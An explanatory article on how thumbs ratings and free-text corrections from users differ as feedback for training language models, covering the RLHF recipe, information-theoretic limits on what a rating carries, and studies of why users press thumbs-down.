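# User ratings and free-text corrections as feedback for language models: what each reveals about what went wrong

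## Ratings, comparisons and corrections: the kinds of feedback and how they reach a model

User feedback on a language model is what people communicate about its responses. Chat products usually collect it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, and each press is a binary rating. People also give free-text feedback, which is anything they write about a response in their own words, whether in a comment box or in their next message. Developers use both kinds to find where a model fails, and often to train the next version. A thumbs-down shows that someone was dissatisfied, and free text can also show what went wrong, although it often doesn't.

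Suppose two users give a model the same contract and ask for a three-sentence summary. Both get the same six-sentence response, which gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 60 and ends with flattery. One user presses thumbs-down. The other writes, "It's 60 days, not 30; the rest is fine." How these two reactions can be used depends partly on how human judgements get into a model.

### How human judgements train a model

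A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of writing, mostly from the web. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained Llama model from Meta was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

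That further training is called post-training, and the classic way to put human judgement into it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The recipe that became standard comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, they ranked sets of four to nine responses that the model had written to the same prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse response, and the researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they trained the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

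The reward model rests on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored response's probability to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made, by minimising −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) for each pair. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a single score does not show whether a response is good or bad until someone fixes a zero point.

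In the last step the language model counts as a policy: a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. Reinforcement learning samples responses, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards whatever scored well. In simplified form, the policy π should maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model as it stood before this step and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint will end up exploiting its mistakes.

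The reward model still approximated the contractors' preferences well enough to be useful. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. Evaluators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The written demonstrations account for part of that preference, but the rankings improved the model further, even though the reward model was given no reasons for them.

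Lambert points out that RLHF treats the entire string of tokens as one action with one reward. In the contract summary, the six sentences, the wrong notice period and the flattery therefore share a single reward. Working out which of them led to that reward is called credit assignment, and no step in the recipe above does this explicitly.

RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. Lambert places it between instruction tuning (imitating good answers) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits domains such as mathematics where answers can be checked automatically. He says RLHF mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. The contract summary doesn't fit neatly into this division, because a reader can check the notice period against the contract, but how much the closing compliment grates is a matter of taste. Language models also do much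 of the judging today, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Ratings, scores and comparisons

The survey *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines human feedback for text generation as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns feedback. Kinds of feedback differ in how many outputs the person looks at and what the person may return.

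In a binary rating, a person gives a single response one of two values. A numeric score also rates a single response, but on a longer scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for instance, uses whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the InstructGPT contractors scored overall quality from 1 to 7. A score can separate a mediocre summary from a disastrous one. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021) notes that binary feedback is easy to collect but misses the cases in between. Even so, a 3 out of 7 doesn't show whether the contract summary lost points for length or for the date.

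In a preference comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, or sometimes calls a tie. Fernandes and colleagues note that people tend to find ranking easier than scoring, and the standard reward model takes comparisons as input. But ranking A above B conveys little about how good either one is or how to improve it, as Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) observe in *Let Me Teach You*. Lambert adds that the preferred response need not even be correct. If two summaries of the contract both wrongly give the notice period as 30 days, one in three sentences and the other in six, a sensible annotator would pick the shorter one, and the wrong notice period would enter the training data as part of the preferred response.

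Thumbs buttons are among the most common ways to collect feedback in a live product, but a thumbs-down applies to a single response, with no second one to compare it with. A developer must either pair that response with another or use a training method designed for single ratings.

### What people put into words

Free text can express things that a fixed rating scale cannot. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a passage about the potential and ethical problems of artificial intelligence, summarized as "AI can change industries." A reviewer scoring the summary by aspect might give it 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance. A written comment, "Misses the ethical concerns", explains why the relevance score is lower.

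*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), another survey, cites a finding that annotators take about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. It presents the extra time as worthwhile because written feedback conveys so much more. That may be true for paid annotators, but it is less obviously true for users in the middle of a task, such as reading a contract. Wang and colleagues say that text expresses a person's intention better than a rating does, but that it is vague and a machine may misread it.

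Text also varies a great deal in what it contains. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took strong responses to difficult prompts and had a model plant an error in each. In one of their examples the damaged response tells the user to delete every record in a database table, where the original removed only inactive accounts. They then had the model write simulated user feedback at three levels. Applied to the notice period, the levels look like this:

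- The user says only that something is wrong: "That's not right."
- The user names the problem: "You've got the notice period wrong."
- The user says how to fix it: "It's 60 days, not 30."

Only the last kind of text counts as a correction. A thousand comments like "That's not right" in effect give a developer the same information as a thousand thumbs-down ratings, but take more work to read. What a person conveys therefore often matters more than whether they type it.

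The levels describe how much a user says about a given flaw, not how many flaws the user covers. For example, "It's 60 days, not 30" gives the developer an exact correction to the date but no information about length, while "Three sentences, please" specifies the length without addressing the date.

Research on human learning has an older version of the same division. Borges and colleagues describe a 1989 model that splits feedback into verification (right or wrong) and elaboration (everything else). Their own scheme further divides the content of feedback, which may describe how the learner did, show the target answer, give instructions for the next attempt, or supply background. These categories help separate two kinds of correction that "say how to fix it" covers. "It's 60 days" supplies the answer, while "Check the termination clause before you state a notice period" gives a procedure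 that would also be of some use on the next contract.

### Who gives the feedback, and whether anyone asked

Developers can request feedback through a rating button, a comment box or an annotator's task sheet. Users also give feedback without being asked, in what they say next in the conversation, and this is called naturally occurring feedback. The correction about the 60 days could reach the developer either way, in the same words.

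Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users gave without being asked in a public collection of conversations with chat models. One of them read the first 300 multi-turn conversations and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. Of these, 77 contained feedback, and they held 101 instances in total. In 37 instances the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. In 18 the user pointed out an error and gave information about it or how to fix it, and in 13 the user only pointed out an error. The remaining 9 were positive. A second annotator who reread part of the sample agreed reasonably well on what was feedback (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

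These are small numbers from one dataset, but fewer than one instance in five explained the error or its remedy, which is a reason to expect less of free text. In the largest group, users started over, which shows that the response failed but leaves the developer to infer why by comparing the two requests. The shortage of praise is unsurprising, since users gain nothing from it but may get a better answer by correcting the model. Silence is hard to read as approval, because a user may notice an error and carry on without mentioning it.

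It also matters whether the person giving feedback is the one who wanted the answer. Paid annotators work from instructions and can compare several responses, taking time over each. The InstructGPT contractors also had to pass a screening test. But they did not write most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator may read a prompt differently from how its author meant it. An annotator given the contract task would probably count six sentences and mark the response down. The user who wrote "the rest is fine" evidently either did not mind the number of sentences or did not count them.

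Users know what they wanted, and their feedback comes from real use. But they follow no common standard, and they may not know the right answer, which is often why they asked. A user who hasn't read the contract could give the faulty summary a thumbs-up.

### What the two reactions offer

Free text can affect a model in two ways. The first is within the conversation, where a correction the user types becomes part of the model's input for its next response. This alone often helps. In the 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback. On feedback from real conversations, the larger of their two main models resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. These figures are rough because an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) decided what counted as resolved,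 and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with human ones. Still, the gap is large for both models, and the larger one often fixed the problem without the comment.

When a model improves its response because a user's comment is in its context, the improvement disappears once the comment is removed, unless training has changed the model itself. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) bases its method on this observation. Training on a comment is less straightforward than training on a rating, because the standard method needs scores or comparisons and a comment is neither. Developers can turn the comment into a score, or use it to produce a better response and train on that. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead compares how the model responds with and without the user's follow-up message in its context, and trains directly on the difference,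 without a reward model.

A thumbs-down needs no such translation. It is already a number, and the training algorithm can use it to lower the probability of the response that received it. But the number doesn't show whether the user objected to the length, the date, the flattery, some combination of these, or something else. The correction identifies the date as an error, but it also includes the comment "the rest is fine", from a user who had asked for three sentences and received six. If the developer takes that comment literally, the model learns that ignoring a length limit is acceptable, even though the length may be why the user who pressed thumbs-down did so.

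What can a developer or a training algorithm justifiably conclude about what went wrong from a user's rating, and what from a free-text correction? What should the model do differently as a result?

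## How much information a rating and a correction carry

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. This measure sets a firm limit on what a developer can learn from one press of a rating button. Free text has a limit too, but it is much less useful to know, because most of a comment may have nothing to do with the flaw.

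### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose a developer is unsure about some outcome Y, for instance whether a response was good, and gives each possible value y a probability p(y). The entropy of Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

summed over all the values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to settle which one occurred, and a certain outcome has 0. The quantity −log₂ p(y) measures how surprising the single value y would be, so entropy is average surprise.

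Now the developer observes X, say a rating. Some uncertainty about Y usually remains, and H(Y | X) stands for its average size. The mutual information is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The mutual information between X and Y is never negative and can't exceed the entropy of either. So a rating can't provide more information about whatever a developer wants to know than the rating's own entropy.

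If a binary rating is negative with probability p, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies this formula to pass-or-fail rewards in reinforcement learning and derives its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. The value falls slowly at first as p moves away from 0.5. When a model makes eight attempts at a task, an even split between passes and failures gives 1.00 bit per attempt, a split of two and six gives 0.81, and a split of one and seven gives 0.54.

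If only 5% of ratings are negative, a rating carries at most 0.29 bits on average. A thumbs-up, which was 95% likely anyway, carries 0.07 bits, while a thumbs-down carries 4.3, so developers have good reason to look at the thumbs-downs first. But all 4.3 bits are about whether the user was dissatisfied. If thumbs-downs were rarer, each would carry more bits but be no more specific about what went wrong.

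Most responses in a live product may get no rating at all. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 99% of responses go unrated, 0.7% get a thumbs-up and 0.3% get a thumbs-down. If no rating counts as a third outcome, each response shown yields at most about 0.09 bits of information. About 0.08 bits come from whether the user pressed a button, and only about 0.009 from which button they pressed. Over a million responses, the choice of button therefore yields at most about 8,800 bits. The decision to press might also be informative, but only if the developer knows why people press, and pressing out of habit leaves the same record as pressing out of annoyance.

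All of these figures describe what a rating could carry if people rated with perfect consistency. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, estimated how much information ratings in a recommender system carry about people's preferences. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so they used data in which people rated the same items twice, and computed the mutual information between the first rating and the second. This estimate should be too low, if anything, because each rating reflects the preference with some noise, and the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, guarantees that further noise or computation can't add information about the source. They found 0.423 bits per rating on a two-point scale, out of a possible 1. A six-point scale gave 0.825 bits out of a possible 2.58, and a ten-point scale gave 0.813 out of 3.32.

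The estimate assumes that preferences did not change between the two ratings, and that the noise in one was independent of the noise in the other. Someone who remembers their first rating and repeats it breaks the second assumption, which would make the figures too high. The figures also concern taste in recommended items and may not carry over to language models, though extra points on a scale seem likely to help more generally until people can no longer use them consistently. Kluver and colleagues note that thumbs ratings take less time than finer scales, but when they combined their figures with timings from another study, the ten-point scale still gave more information per second (0.188 bits, compared with 0.108 for thumbs).

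### Whether a response was bad, and why

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know whether a response was bad and what was wrong with it. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) released FITS, a dataset that records both. Crowdworkers talked to chatbots that could search the internet, and the workers assigned a single cause to each unsatisfactory response. Of the 38,523 responses in the first round of training data, they called 19,868 good. They attributed 5,179 failures to a poor search query, 6,875 to poor use of the search results, and 6,601 to some other problem with the response.

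Let C be the verdict on a response, with four possible values: good, or one of the three causes of failure. Someone who knows only the totals and has to guess C for a randomly chosen response faces 1.76 bits of uncertainty. Let B record only whether the response was bad. The total then splits into two parts:

H(C) = H(B) + P(bad) · H(C | bad)

1.76 = 1.00 + 0.484 × 1.57.

Because the workers called almost exactly half of the responses good, an accurate binary rating would remove very nearly 1 bit of uncertainty, more than half of the total. The rating is less useful for diagnosis than this suggests, because all three causes produce the same thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the causes have probabilities of 28%, 37% and 35%, which leaves 1.57 bits of uncertainty, close to the 1.58 bits for three equally likely causes. A developer who always blamed the most common cause would be wrong 63% of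 the time.

The calculation assumes that every rating is accurate, which is generous. If workers had pressed the wrong button one time in ten, independently of everything else, a rating would have given about 0.53 bits about whether the response was bad, instead of 1.00. The calculation also relies on a form that allowed only one cause per response, which is too strict. The contract summary had three flaws, and a user might object to any combination of them, which makes seven possible complaints and up to 2.8 bits of uncertainty.

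Developers can usually read the conversation, so it is too strict to assume that they see only the rating. Anyone who opens the contract summary can count six sentences where the user asked for three. Reading the conversation or comparing many rated responses may remove much of the 1.57 bits of uncertainty, but the information about the cause then comes from somewhere other than the individual rating.

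### Finer scores and longer comments

A five-star score can carry up to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, more than the entire 1.76 bits of uncertainty in FITS. Stars could therefore convey both whether a response failed and why, if people agreed on a code such as one star for a bad search and two for misused results. In practice, people use stars to rate how good or bad a response was, and the severity of a failure may be unrelated to its cause. If all three kinds of failure in FITS drew the same mixture of one-star and two-star scores, the scores would not help identify the cause, however well they separated poor responses from terrible ones.

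Causes sometimes differ in severity. If every failure caused by a bad search query received one star and every other failure received two, the rating would supply 0.85 of the 1.57 bits, because one star would identify the cause and two stars would leave the other two causes almost equally likely. To use this, the developer must already know which ratings go with which causes, and learning that requires some responses for which people named the cause.

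*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that a single number captures far less than verbal feedback, and that mapping mixed feedback to a number can be arbitrary. Suppose a user corrects a notice period by writing, "It's 60 days, not 30; the rest is fine." That might be a 2 out of 5 from someone about to send a letter that relies on the date, or a 4 from someone who wanted the gist. No score would tell the developer the correct notice period.

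A text comment doesn't always carry more information about the flaw than a rating does. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines on compute-efficient methods of fine-tuning, says the log loss on text in language-model datasets is usually around 1 bit per token. At that rate a 40-token comment holds about 40 bits, but most of them concern the user's choice of words. The mutual information between a comment T and the cause C can't exceed the uncertainty about the cause, so after a thumbs-down in FITS, a comment could contribute at most 1.57 bits to the choice among the three causes. The single word "search" could contribute all 1.57 bits, while a long complaint about having asked twice already might contribute none.

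A correction can carry information that a list of three causes can't capture. If a reader thought eight notice periods equally plausible, "60 days" would supply 3 bits about the right answer, in addition to identifying the date as the problem. But few of the comments that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found in real conversations contained this kind of information.

### What the learner can take in

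Mutual information assumes that whoever receives a message can work out everything that follows from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with this assumption using intercepted messages in an enemy's cipher. In Shannon's sense, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decipher them, but they are nearly useless to someone without that computation.

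Their remedy is to restrict attention to a family V of predictors that the observer could actually use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without X. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it doesn't, processing a message can increase the usable information in it, which the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. For example, deciphering the messages adds a great deal of usable information but no Shannon information.

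User comments often need a milder kind of deciphering. "See clause 14" is an exact correction for a model that has the contract in its input, but useless to a training process that kept only the comment. A developer can increase the usable information in a rambling complaint, as decryption does, by having a language model condense it into "wrong notice period", provided that the condensed version is right. Usable information can't be negative on average over the data, because the family of predictors must include some that ignore the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative on a single example, which means the model would have predicted better without the input. A sarcastic "brilliant, thanks" after a wrong answer could easily have that effect.

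The training method also limits how much a model can learn from a rating. Thinking Machines prove this for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that most RLHF uses. These methods sample a response and compute the change to the model's parameters that would make it more likely. They then multiply this change by a single number called the advantage, which measures how much better or worse than expected the response scored. Only the advantage depends on what the evaluator wants, because the model and the sampled response determine the rest of the update. By the data processing inequality, the update can't carry more information about the evaluator's wishes than the advantage does, and an advantage with B distinguishable levels carries at most log₂ B bits.

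So if a developer turns "It's 60 days, not 30" into a score of −1 and trains on the score, the update can carry no more information about what the user wanted than an update from a bare thumbs-down, because the score leaves out the content of the comment. The proof doesn't cover every method, and Thinking Machines says that the limit of roughly 1 bit per response may apply only to policy gradients. Training that uses the words of the correction directly is not subject to it.

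The amounts of information are small by the standards of machine learning. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, it could have absorbed at most 320,000 bits over the whole run. Training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. We would expect this if there was little to absorb, but it doesn't show how much the model did absorb. The model still got better at mathematics, so the number of bits seems a poor measure of how far feedback can improve a model.

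### Counting attempts instead of bits

Another way to measure the value of feedback is to count the attempts a learner needs before it responds well. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, presents a mathematical model built around this count.

In their model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, which here would be a response. Each action has a reward, but the learner never sees it and receives feedback in words instead. The learner has a set of hypotheses, one of which is true, but it doesn't know which. Each hypothesis describes the situation fully enough to determine the reward and the feedback for every action. For a recommender system, a hypothesis might describe a user's taste in films.

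A component called the verifier checks each hypothesis against the feedback on an action. It returns a penalty of up to 1 if the hypothesis is inconsistent with the feedback and 0 otherwise, so a score of 0 doesn't prove the hypothesis true. The paper's example is a coin whose probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner bets on heads and is told "match", the verifier eliminates the hypothesis that heads never comes up. If the learner is told "miss", all three hypotheses survive, because each of them allows tails. Had the feedback added that the coin seems to favour tails, the verifier could have eliminated 0.5.

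Similarly, a thumbs-down on the contract summary doesn't show which flaw the user minds. The correction "It's 60 days, not 30" shows that the date was wrong, but not whether the user also minds the length.

Xu, Nie and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard a problem is. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action's reward is still in doubt, meaning that two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but give that action noticeably different rewards. When the dimension is small, feedback on a few actions is enough to determine how good all the others are. It is named after the eluder dimension, an older measure that does the same for learners that see rewards.

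The dimension also appears in the paper's bound on the regret of its algorithm, HELiX. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action. HELiX keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, it picks that action. Otherwise, it picks the best action under the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward. Over T attempts, HELiX's regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, apart from a factor for the size of the hypothesis set. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks sooner when the dimension is small.

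The effect of different kinds of feedback is easiest to see in the paper's example of a hidden solution with L steps. Each step has |S| possible options, of which one is right, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The learner proposes a complete solution and gets one of four kinds of feedback:

- If it learns only whether the whole solution is right, the dimension is of the order |S|^L, because the learner has to search through whole sequences.
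- If it learns the place of the first wrong step, the order is |S|L. The learner can fix the steps one at a time, but has to try options at each.
- If it learns the correction of the first wrong step, the order is L, and the number of options no longer matters.
- If it learns the complete solution, the order is 1.

With 10 options and 5 steps, there are 100,000 possible solutions. The table gives the orders for this case, which describe how the difficulty grows but are not exact counts of attempts. The third column therefore gives the most attempts a systematic learner could need, including the final, correct one. The last column gives the entropy of the feedback on the first attempt, which is the number of bits the learner should expect from it if all 100,000 solutions are equally likely.

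| Feedback on each attempt | Order of the dimension | Most attempts needed | Bits expected from the first feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Place of the first wrong step | 50 | 46 | 0.5 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | 5 | 6 | 3.7 |
| The complete solution | 1 | 2 | 16.6 |

Pass-or-fail feedback does badly here because the result is almost always "wrong". A first attempt has one chance in 100,000 of being right, so a "wrong" is expected and rules out only one solution. Most of the improvement comes from the second row, which involves no correction, so most of what a rating lacks in this example is the location of the error.

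How much a correction adds to that depends on the number of possible answers. In another of the paper's examples, the hidden solution is a string of zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each digit as right or wrong. One attempt is enough to reveal the whole string, because a wrong 0 must be a 1. With pass-or-fail feedback, the difficulty grows as 2^L, where L is the number of digits, and a 20-digit string has over a million possibilities. Marking a yes-or-no answer wrong likewise reveals the right answer, but marking a notice period wrong leaves many possible lengths, so a correction adds more there.

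### How far the model applies to users

The paper also proves that learning from text is no harder than learning from rewards, provided the feedback lets the verifier tell hypotheses apart at least as well as their rewards would. A real correction can fail this condition. For example, "It's 60 days, not 30" doesn't reveal whether the user thought the summary was acceptable overall, whereas a thumbs-down does. A developer who replaces ratings with corrections could learn what went wrong but no longer know whether users found the response acceptable.

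The other results rest on assumptions that may not hold for feedback from users. The learner's set of hypotheses has to include the true one. A system that considers only factual errors can't discover that someone dislikes flattery, whatever that person writes. The learner also has to interpret the feedback, and many comments are vague or sarcastic.

The most fragile assumption is that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that, on average, no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. Random slips and occasional misreadings do no lasting harm under this assumption, but errors in a consistent direction do. Suppose the summary's length was a fault by the user's own standards, but the user didn't count the sentences and wrote "the rest is fine". A verifier that treats this comment as accurate rules out the true hypothesis. If most users overlook length in this way, more feedback will only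 strengthen the wrong conclusion. Xu, Nie and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the verifier has a small systematic error, but with an added loss on every attempt that further feedback doesn't remove.

They checked one consequence of the assumption by hand. In ten games of Battleship played by a language model running HELiX, the true hypothesis was among the model's candidates at about 96% of the steps. This is encouraging for Battleship, where a program reports hits and misses objectively and without error. HELiX also outscored ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper, but used roughly four times as many tokens. Both methods received the same feedback, so the experiments support the algorithm, but only the theory supports the comparison between text and rewards.

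The theory also has a gap, which the paper acknowledges. A large transfer eluder dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If the feedback names the best action, learning is trivial, but the dimension can still be infinite when the rewards of the other actions remain unknown. The analysis assumes worst-case behavior from the verifier, whereas language models already have habits of interpreting feedback. When told the right answer, a model tends to use it without working out the value of every alternative.

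Prior knowledge also helps with ratings, probably more than with corrections, because learning from ratings takes more attempts to begin with. The figure of 100,000 assumed that all ten options at each step were equally likely. If a pretrained model has already narrowed each step to two plausible options, the number of attempts needed with pass-or-fail feedback falls to the order of 2^5 = 32, while with corrections it stays on the order of 5. If the model picks the right option 90% of the time at each step, 59% of its attempts are already right. A pass-or-fail verdict then carries 0.98 bits, close to the maximum, and a learner that keeps sampling needs fewer than two attempts on average, so corrections can save few attempts. The larger model in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' revision experiment was in a similar position, since it fixed most faulty responses without seeing the user's comment.

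The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, argues that reinforcement learning can work with little information because that information is relevant to the task. Pretraining gives a model information on every token, but most of it is irrelevant to any particular task. A reward at the end of a long response gives perhaps one bit, but that bit is entirely about success. A strong pretrained model may need only a few such bits to do the task well. As evidence, the essay cites imitation learning on a model's own successful responses, which provides far more bits per response but, it says, works less well than reinforcement learning. The essay also acknowledges that so little information could never teach a model language from scratch.

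This seems right, but the essay assumes for the sake of argument that the reward measures exactly what people want. A thumbs-down on the contract summary is a less specific bit, since it could refer to any of the three flaws.

Feedback of a few bits can also only be used to select among outputs the model already produces. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that selecting one of N fixed candidates introduces at most log₂ N bits, and adds that this little information can produce a large difference in score. If a model writes eight summaries and one has the right notice period, choosing that one takes at most 3 bits and raises the share of correct answers from one in eight to 100%. If none has it, selection can't help. Policy gradient training has the same limit. Thinking Machines notes that when a policy never earns any reward, the advantage has zero entropy and the policy learns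 nothing.

This may not matter much for the notice period, because the contract is in the prompt and a model that tries again will often find the right clause. It matters more for things only the user knows. If a law firm calls its clients "members", a model could write hundreds of summaries without using the word, and a thumbs-down on each would not reveal what was missing. The user can supply the word in a single correction, such as "we say members, not clients".

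## Tracing a negative rating to a flaw

A thumbs-down on the contract summary could be a reaction to any of its three flaws, or to something the summary doesn't show. To act on the rating, a developer has to work out what caused it. The same problem comes up in training, where a single score applies to hundreds of tokens.

### What one thumbs-down can mean

When a user asks a model to summarize a contract and gives the response a negative rating, the user may have spotted a factual error or noticed that the summary leaves out an important clause. The response may be too long, or its tone may be irritating. The model may have misread the request, perhaps by summarizing the whole contract for someone who wanted only the termination terms, or it may have refused to help. Sometimes the user dislikes a correct response, as a tenant might on learning that she has to give 60 days' notice. The problem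 may also be with the product, such as a page that took a minute to load, or the user may have pressed the wrong button.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) comes close to directly counting the causes of negative ratings. The researchers ran a public website where a language model commented on academic papers and users could like or dislike each comment. In thirteen weeks, users disliked 283 of the 27,587 comments. An LLM judge compared each disliked comment with the paper and picked one likely reason for the dislike, and the researchers checked a sample of its choices by hand.

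| Likely reason for the dislike | Share |
|---|---|
| The comment flagged a problem that did not exist | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The comment was valid but trivial | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded an unreasonable amount of detail | 15.2% |
| The comment was about a fault in converting the file to text | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 0.4% |

More than a fifth of the dislikes were for comments that the judge considered correct, although the manual checks suggested that some of these comments were minor. Training the system to avoid whatever users disliked would therefore also teach it to withhold some valid criticism. The judge decided whether each comment was correct, not why the user disliked it, so the table counts a false comment as a false alarm even if the user disliked it for sounding arrogant.

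People asked to explain a rating often give several reasons. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, paid 776 people to talk to a voice assistant for ten minutes, rate the conversation and explain the rating. They used a language model to identify dissatisfaction or a suggested improvement in 621 of the explanations and sort these into 25 categories, with more than one allowed per person. The most common complaint was a robotic speaking style (42.8%). Others were failed tasks (23.7%), slow responses (23.0%), wordiness (17.2%), misunderstood requests (13.2%), incomplete answers (6.3%) and incorrect information (4.7%). The 621 people made 1,536 complaints, or about 2.5 each. The researchers had urged people on the rating form to be critical, which may have raised the number.

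A complaint also doesn't show how much the flaw mattered. The assistant with the highest satisfaction, 4.98 out of 6, also drew the most complaints about slowness. The delay evidently didn't spoil the conversation for its users.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had annotators classify users' expressions of dissatisfaction in 50 conversations with ChatGPT. Factual errors accounted for 18.6%, style for 7.0% and insufficient detail for 5.5%. The largest category, at 50.4%, was requests for revision, which includes users who just repeated their question. This category describes what users did next but does not identify the cause of their dissatisfaction. The annotators also agreed only moderately on which messages expressed dissatisfaction (Cohen's kappa of 0.54).

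Factual mistakes make up about 5% of complaints about voice assistants, 19% of those in ChatGPT conversations and 39% of dislikes on the review website. The studies used different methods, but the range is wide enough that a developer can't safely borrow figures from another product. The figures also change as models improve. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users who pressed thumbs-down on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022, gave "nonsensical" or "off topic" as the reason more than 80% of the time. That is unlikely to be true of current models.

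Refusals seem to explain little of the negative feedback users give. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in two public collections of conversations, and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. The result could be different for a product that refuses more often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. So a user's rating of one refusal may depend on how many others they have seen.

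Some problems may never show up in thumbs ratings. In the usability study *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant responses. But when a problem seemed technical or potentially harmful, some looked for another way to report it instead.

None of these studies measures how many ratings were accidental. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowdworkers who reviewed ratings of the chatbot disagreed with 21% of the thumbs-downs. That figure probably includes most of the accidental ones, but also differences of opinion.

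A developer can check for some product faults without the user's help, because servers log errors and delays. *TRACE* (2026), a system for improving AI agents, groups a thumbs-down with database errors, timeouts and abandoned sessions. Any of these triggers a separate step that looks for the root cause.

### Diagnosing the contract summary

Suppose the developer somehow knew how much each flaw in the contract summary bothers users. The wrong figure would be enough to provoke a thumbs-down from 30% of them, the length from 10% and the flattery from 5%, all independently of one another. A user then refrains from pressing thumbs-down only if none of the three flaws is enough, which has a probability of

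(1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.5985.

The chance of a thumbs-down is therefore 0.4015. After a thumbs-down, the probability that a given flaw was a sufficient cause is that flaw's rate divided by 0.4015, which is 0.75 for the wrong figure, 0.25 for the length and 0.12 for the flattery. The three probabilities add up to more than 1 because about 12% of thumbs-downs have more than one sufficient cause.

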